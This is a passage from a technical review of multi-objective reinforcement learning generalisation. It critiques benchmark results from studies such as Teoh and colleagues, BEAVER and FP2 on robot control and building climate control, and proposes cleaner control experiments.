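No algorithm gets more than two-thirds of the attainable hypervolume in any domain. Envelope Q-learning, which found nearly all 64 fruits in a fixed tree, scores 0.18 on LunarLander, 0.08 on Mario and 0.02 on LavaGrid. The two ratios also differ widely. EUGR is of little use on LavaGrid because utilities there are mostly negative, which makes their ratio hard to interpret.

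Unusual environments explain only part of the shortfall. On HalfCheetah, GPI-LS has an NHGR of only 0.26 in the default environment, compared with 0.14 on a slippery floor and 0.10 in the hard environment, so most of the loss is already present in the default one. The agent seems to have trouble learning many environments at once, even before it has to transfer to new ones. Tuning may also contribute, because Teoh and colleagues could try only settings close to those that had worked in single environments.

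Two agents were compared in LavaGrid by plotting the squares they visited under three weightings of lava and time. A specialist took the best routes, while an agent trained on many mazes wandered at random until it happened to cross the goals. However, the specialist used GPI-LS and the other agent used MORL/D, so they differed in algorithm as well as training.

The withheld Mario stage, 3-3, looks like a mixture of three training stages. The agents scored negligibly on it, and Teoh and colleagues suggest that they had memorised sequences of moves for particular stages. That may well be right, but the best algorithm averages only 0.12 over all the test stages, so its score on 3-3 could not fall far below that average. Training another agent with stage 3-3 included would show whether the stage is hard even for agents trained on it.

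### Three suspected causes

Teoh and colleagues also look for weaknesses in the algorithms. Many methods keep an archive of undominated policies and discard the rest. Suppose C earns (7, 7) on a dry floor and a careful gait earns (4, 4) on ice. An algorithm that compares these numbers directly will discard the careful gait, even if C would earn only (1, 1) on ice. The archive then fills with policies for easy environments. This explanation is plausible, but MORL/D also keeps an archive and was the most consistent performer, so this can't be the decisive weakness.

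The second possible cause is the weighted sum. In a single environment, randomising between two policies can achieve any average return between theirs, so weighted sums miss less than they otherwise would. Teoh and colleagues point out that this argument may not hold when the agent needs memory to identify a hidden context.

Nonlinear scoring can misjudge a policy, as already seen in gTLO, because the estimates it scores are averages over different outcomes. For a user who cares only about the worse objective, an even mixture of A and B appears to be worth 5.5, though every run scores 1. Hidden contexts make such mixtures more common because the same actions lead to different returns. Weighted sums avoid this error, so moving away from them could solve one problem but introduce this one. The paper does not test any of these explanations separately.

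### Buildings with other walls and climates

*BEAVER* (Liu, Umenberger and Chen, 2025) applies the same formal setting to heating and cooling. The objectives are comfort and energy cost, and the controller cannot observe the context, which is the building's insulation and the local climate. The paper tests two versions of C-MORL, another recent algorithm, in five buildings with different walls. One version was trained in a single building and the other in a random mixture of buildings.

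Four of the buildings gave similar results. In the fifth, hypervolume was 84.9 million after training in a single building, compared with 92.7 to 97.6 million in the other four. Training on the mixture raised it only to 85.9 million, a gain about the size of the spread between runs.

Changing the climate had a larger effect. A controller trained in a warm marine climate had a hypervolume of 10.13 there, 10.00 in a hot humid climate and 8.59 in a warm humid one. Liu and colleagues see this as limited generalisation, but they report raw hypervolume without comparing it with a specialist's in each climate. Comfort may take more energy in some climates, so even a perfect controller would score lower there. Dividing by a specialist's result, as NHGR does, would show whether this explains the lower scores.

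Training on varied environments must also cover their combinations with different weights. *Generalizable Pareto-Optimal Offloading with Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Edge Computing* (2025), which schedules computing tasks across nearby and distant servers, pairs each of its evenly spaced weight vectors with a different random environment in every round of training. This suggests a more precise test than any above. An agent could train at all weights on dry floors but only below w = 0.5 on ice, and then be tested at w = 0.9 on ice. It would have seen that weight and that floor in training, but never together.

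### Does a single reward limit generalisation?

Teoh and colleagues argue that training on several objectives is useful even to a stakeholder who only wants a robot to move forward. They reason that moving forward takes different behaviour in different environments, and an agent trained on one fixed reward tends to learn one behaviour for all of them. An agent trained on several objectives learns a range of behaviours, and the stakeholder can pick one that suits the conditions.

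Their experiment uses the standard Hopper reward,

1.5 × speed + 0.001 × control cost + bonus for staying upright.

Teoh and colleagues trained SAC directly on the standard reward, in the same randomised environments as the multi-objective agents. In each test environment, they sampled return vectors from each multi-objective agent's front, scored them with the standard reward and kept that agent's highest score. SAC got the same number of attempts. Several multi-objective agents beat SAC by large margins in all six Hopper environments, and in other domains the leading ones often matched or beat it.

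The best weights differed between environments. On the default floor, the winning MORL/D policy had a high weight on speed and leaned forward. On the slippery floor, the winning policy's weights balanced speed with torso height, which kept the robot upright. In the hard environment, the best weights emphasised height and low control cost.

However, the comparison favours the multi-objective agents. Taking the best of many attempts gives a single-policy agent only its luckiest run, but gives a multi-objective agent whichever of its policies happens to suit the environment. To get the same benefit, a user would have to try many weights on the ice first and accept some falls, much as with TORA's safety settings.

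The result also doesn't show that a single reward can't express the right behaviour. By definition, no policy can earn more of the standard reward than the best policy for that reward. If the robot can tell what floor it is on from its recent movements, one policy could lean forward on dry ground and stay upright on ice. SAC failed to find such a policy, and practising varied behaviour during training may be a good way to avoid that failure.

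The same finding is bad for a user who states weights. In MO-Gymnasium's Hopper, some weights match the standard reward. If the agent adapted correctly to each floor, those weights would earn the highest standard reward on all of them. Instead, the user needs different weights on each floor to get the same result. The weights no longer have a fixed meaning, and neither NHGR nor EUGR can detect this loss of control.

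### FP2 on a robot it never trained on

Yang and colleagues change the whole robot instead of its floor. They train FP2, the planner from the Shattered and Narrow experiments, on five of the six D4MORL tasks and test it zero-shot on the sixth. They then train it for 1,000 gradient steps on data from the held-out task. Because the robots have different numbers of joints, the researchers pad the shorter state and action vectors with zeros and exclude this padding from the training loss.

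The table gives hypervolume, with the alignment score in brackets. The scratch version is the same network trained on the held-out task alone for 1,000 steps. MODULI first trained on the other five tasks, then got the same 1,000 steps as FP2. Units differ between rows.

| Held-out task | Scratch | FP2, zero-shot | FP2, 1,000 steps | MODULI, 1,000 steps | FP2 trained on the task's full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
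| Ant | 3.83 (0.11) | 5.45 (0.88) | 6.13 (0.93) | 4.25 (0.64) | 6.40 (0.97) |
| HalfCheetah | 2.86 (0.47) | 4.65 (0.90) | 4.95 (0.98) | 3.82 (0.55) | 5.79 (0.99) |
| Hopper | 1.30 (0.38) | 1.20 (0.32) | 1.87 (0.54) | 1.15 (0.44) | 2.10 (0.99) |
| Swimmer | 2.45 (0.41) | 2.95 (0.81) | 3.17 (0.96) | 2.85 (0.43) | 3.26 (0.99) |
| Walker2d | 1.84 (0.22) | 3.90 (0.80) | 5.05 (0.93) | 3.70 (0.72) | 5.22 (0.99) |
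| Hopper-3obj | 2.80 (0.13) | 3.14 (0.91) | 3.20 (0.94) | 2.55 (0.83) | 3.76 (0.99) |

After 1,000 steps, FP2 outperforms both alternatives on every task and reaches 85% to 97% of the hypervolume it achieves with the task's full data. Experience with other robots clearly speeds up learning. It may not improve the final result, because 1,000 steps is very little training for a network that starts from scratch, and a longer run could close the gap.

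The few-shot scores are also weak evidence of generalisation to new weights, because the agent has by then trained on the new robot's trajectories and their weights. The zero-shot scores are the better test. Zero-shot FP2 beats training from scratch on five of the six tasks and beats the adapted MODULI on all six, though only narrowly on Hopper.

Hopper is the only environment where zero-shot FP2 does worse than the scratch version, though it should be one of the easiest cases. Hopper and Hopper-3obj have the same numbers of state entries and actions and appear to be the same one-legged robot with different objectives. When either is held out, the other stays in the training set, so neither is a fully new robot. Yang and colleagues attribute Hopper's poor alignment in mixed training to conflicts with Hopper-3obj. If they are right, the network transferred less well to a familiar robot with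 a new set of objectives than to an unfamiliar robot.

The zero-shot score on Ant is surprising for the opposite reason. Ant has 27 state entries and eight actions, while no other robot in the set has more than 17 state entries or six actions. With Ant held out, ten state entries and two actions contained only padding during training, so the network was never trained to control two of Ant's eight joints. It still reached 85% of the full-data hypervolume. Information from Ant may have helped, for instance if the program rescaled states using averages from Ant's own data. An independent rerun would be worthwhile before anyone builds on this result.

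The held-out environments differed from the training environments more in the agent's body than in the objectives. HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Walker2d share the same two objectives, so when one of them is held out, FP2 has already learned from the other two how the weights apply to those objectives.

### Ten manipulation tasks without a success score

In a further trial, Yang and colleagues trained FP2 and MODULI on all six tasks, then tested them without adaptation on ten tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a robot arm pushes objects, opens doors and inserts pegs. The two objectives were movement speed and control cost. FP2's average hypervolume was 1.52 and MODULI's was 1.39, and FP2 was ahead on all ten tasks. FP2's average sparsity was lower, at 3.1 compared with 13.2.

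Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these scores don't measure whether the arm opened the door, since neither model had learned anything about the tasks' goals. An arm could score well by moving aimlessly, as long as it moved quickly for one user and slowly for another. FP2's hypervolume also varies only between 1.46 and 1.65 across tasks as different as reaching for a point and inserting a peg, which suggests that the task hardly affects the score.

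Two simple comparisons are missing. A controller that moves randomly, with larger movements when speed has a higher weight, would show how much of the 1.52 requires learning. An alignment score or expected utility would show whether the weights control the arm's speed at all, which hypervolume and sparsity cannot show.

### A learned trade-off or general practice at moving

Yang and colleagues say that FP2 carries a reusable "trade-off prior" from robot to robot, meaning general knowledge of how behaviour should change with the objective weights. They concede that their tests have not separated the effect of this prior from the benefit of training on many trajectories of any kind. A network trained on the movements of five robots learns that joints swing rhythmically and that successive states connect smoothly, which could help with a sixth robot even if the network had learned nothing about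 the objective weights.

The comparison with training from scratch cannot separate the benefit of practice at moving from the benefit of learning trade-offs, because the scratch version has had neither. The comparison with MODULI can't either, since MODULI was also trained on weighted trajectories from the other robots. A cleaner control would be to pre-train FP2 on the same five tasks with the weights shuffled among the trajectories, then give it the usual 1,000 steps on the sixth. The training data would contain the same movements, but with no connection between movements and weights. If this version adapted as well as the original, the gain would come from practice at moving. Any shortfall would measure how much learning the trade-offs had added.
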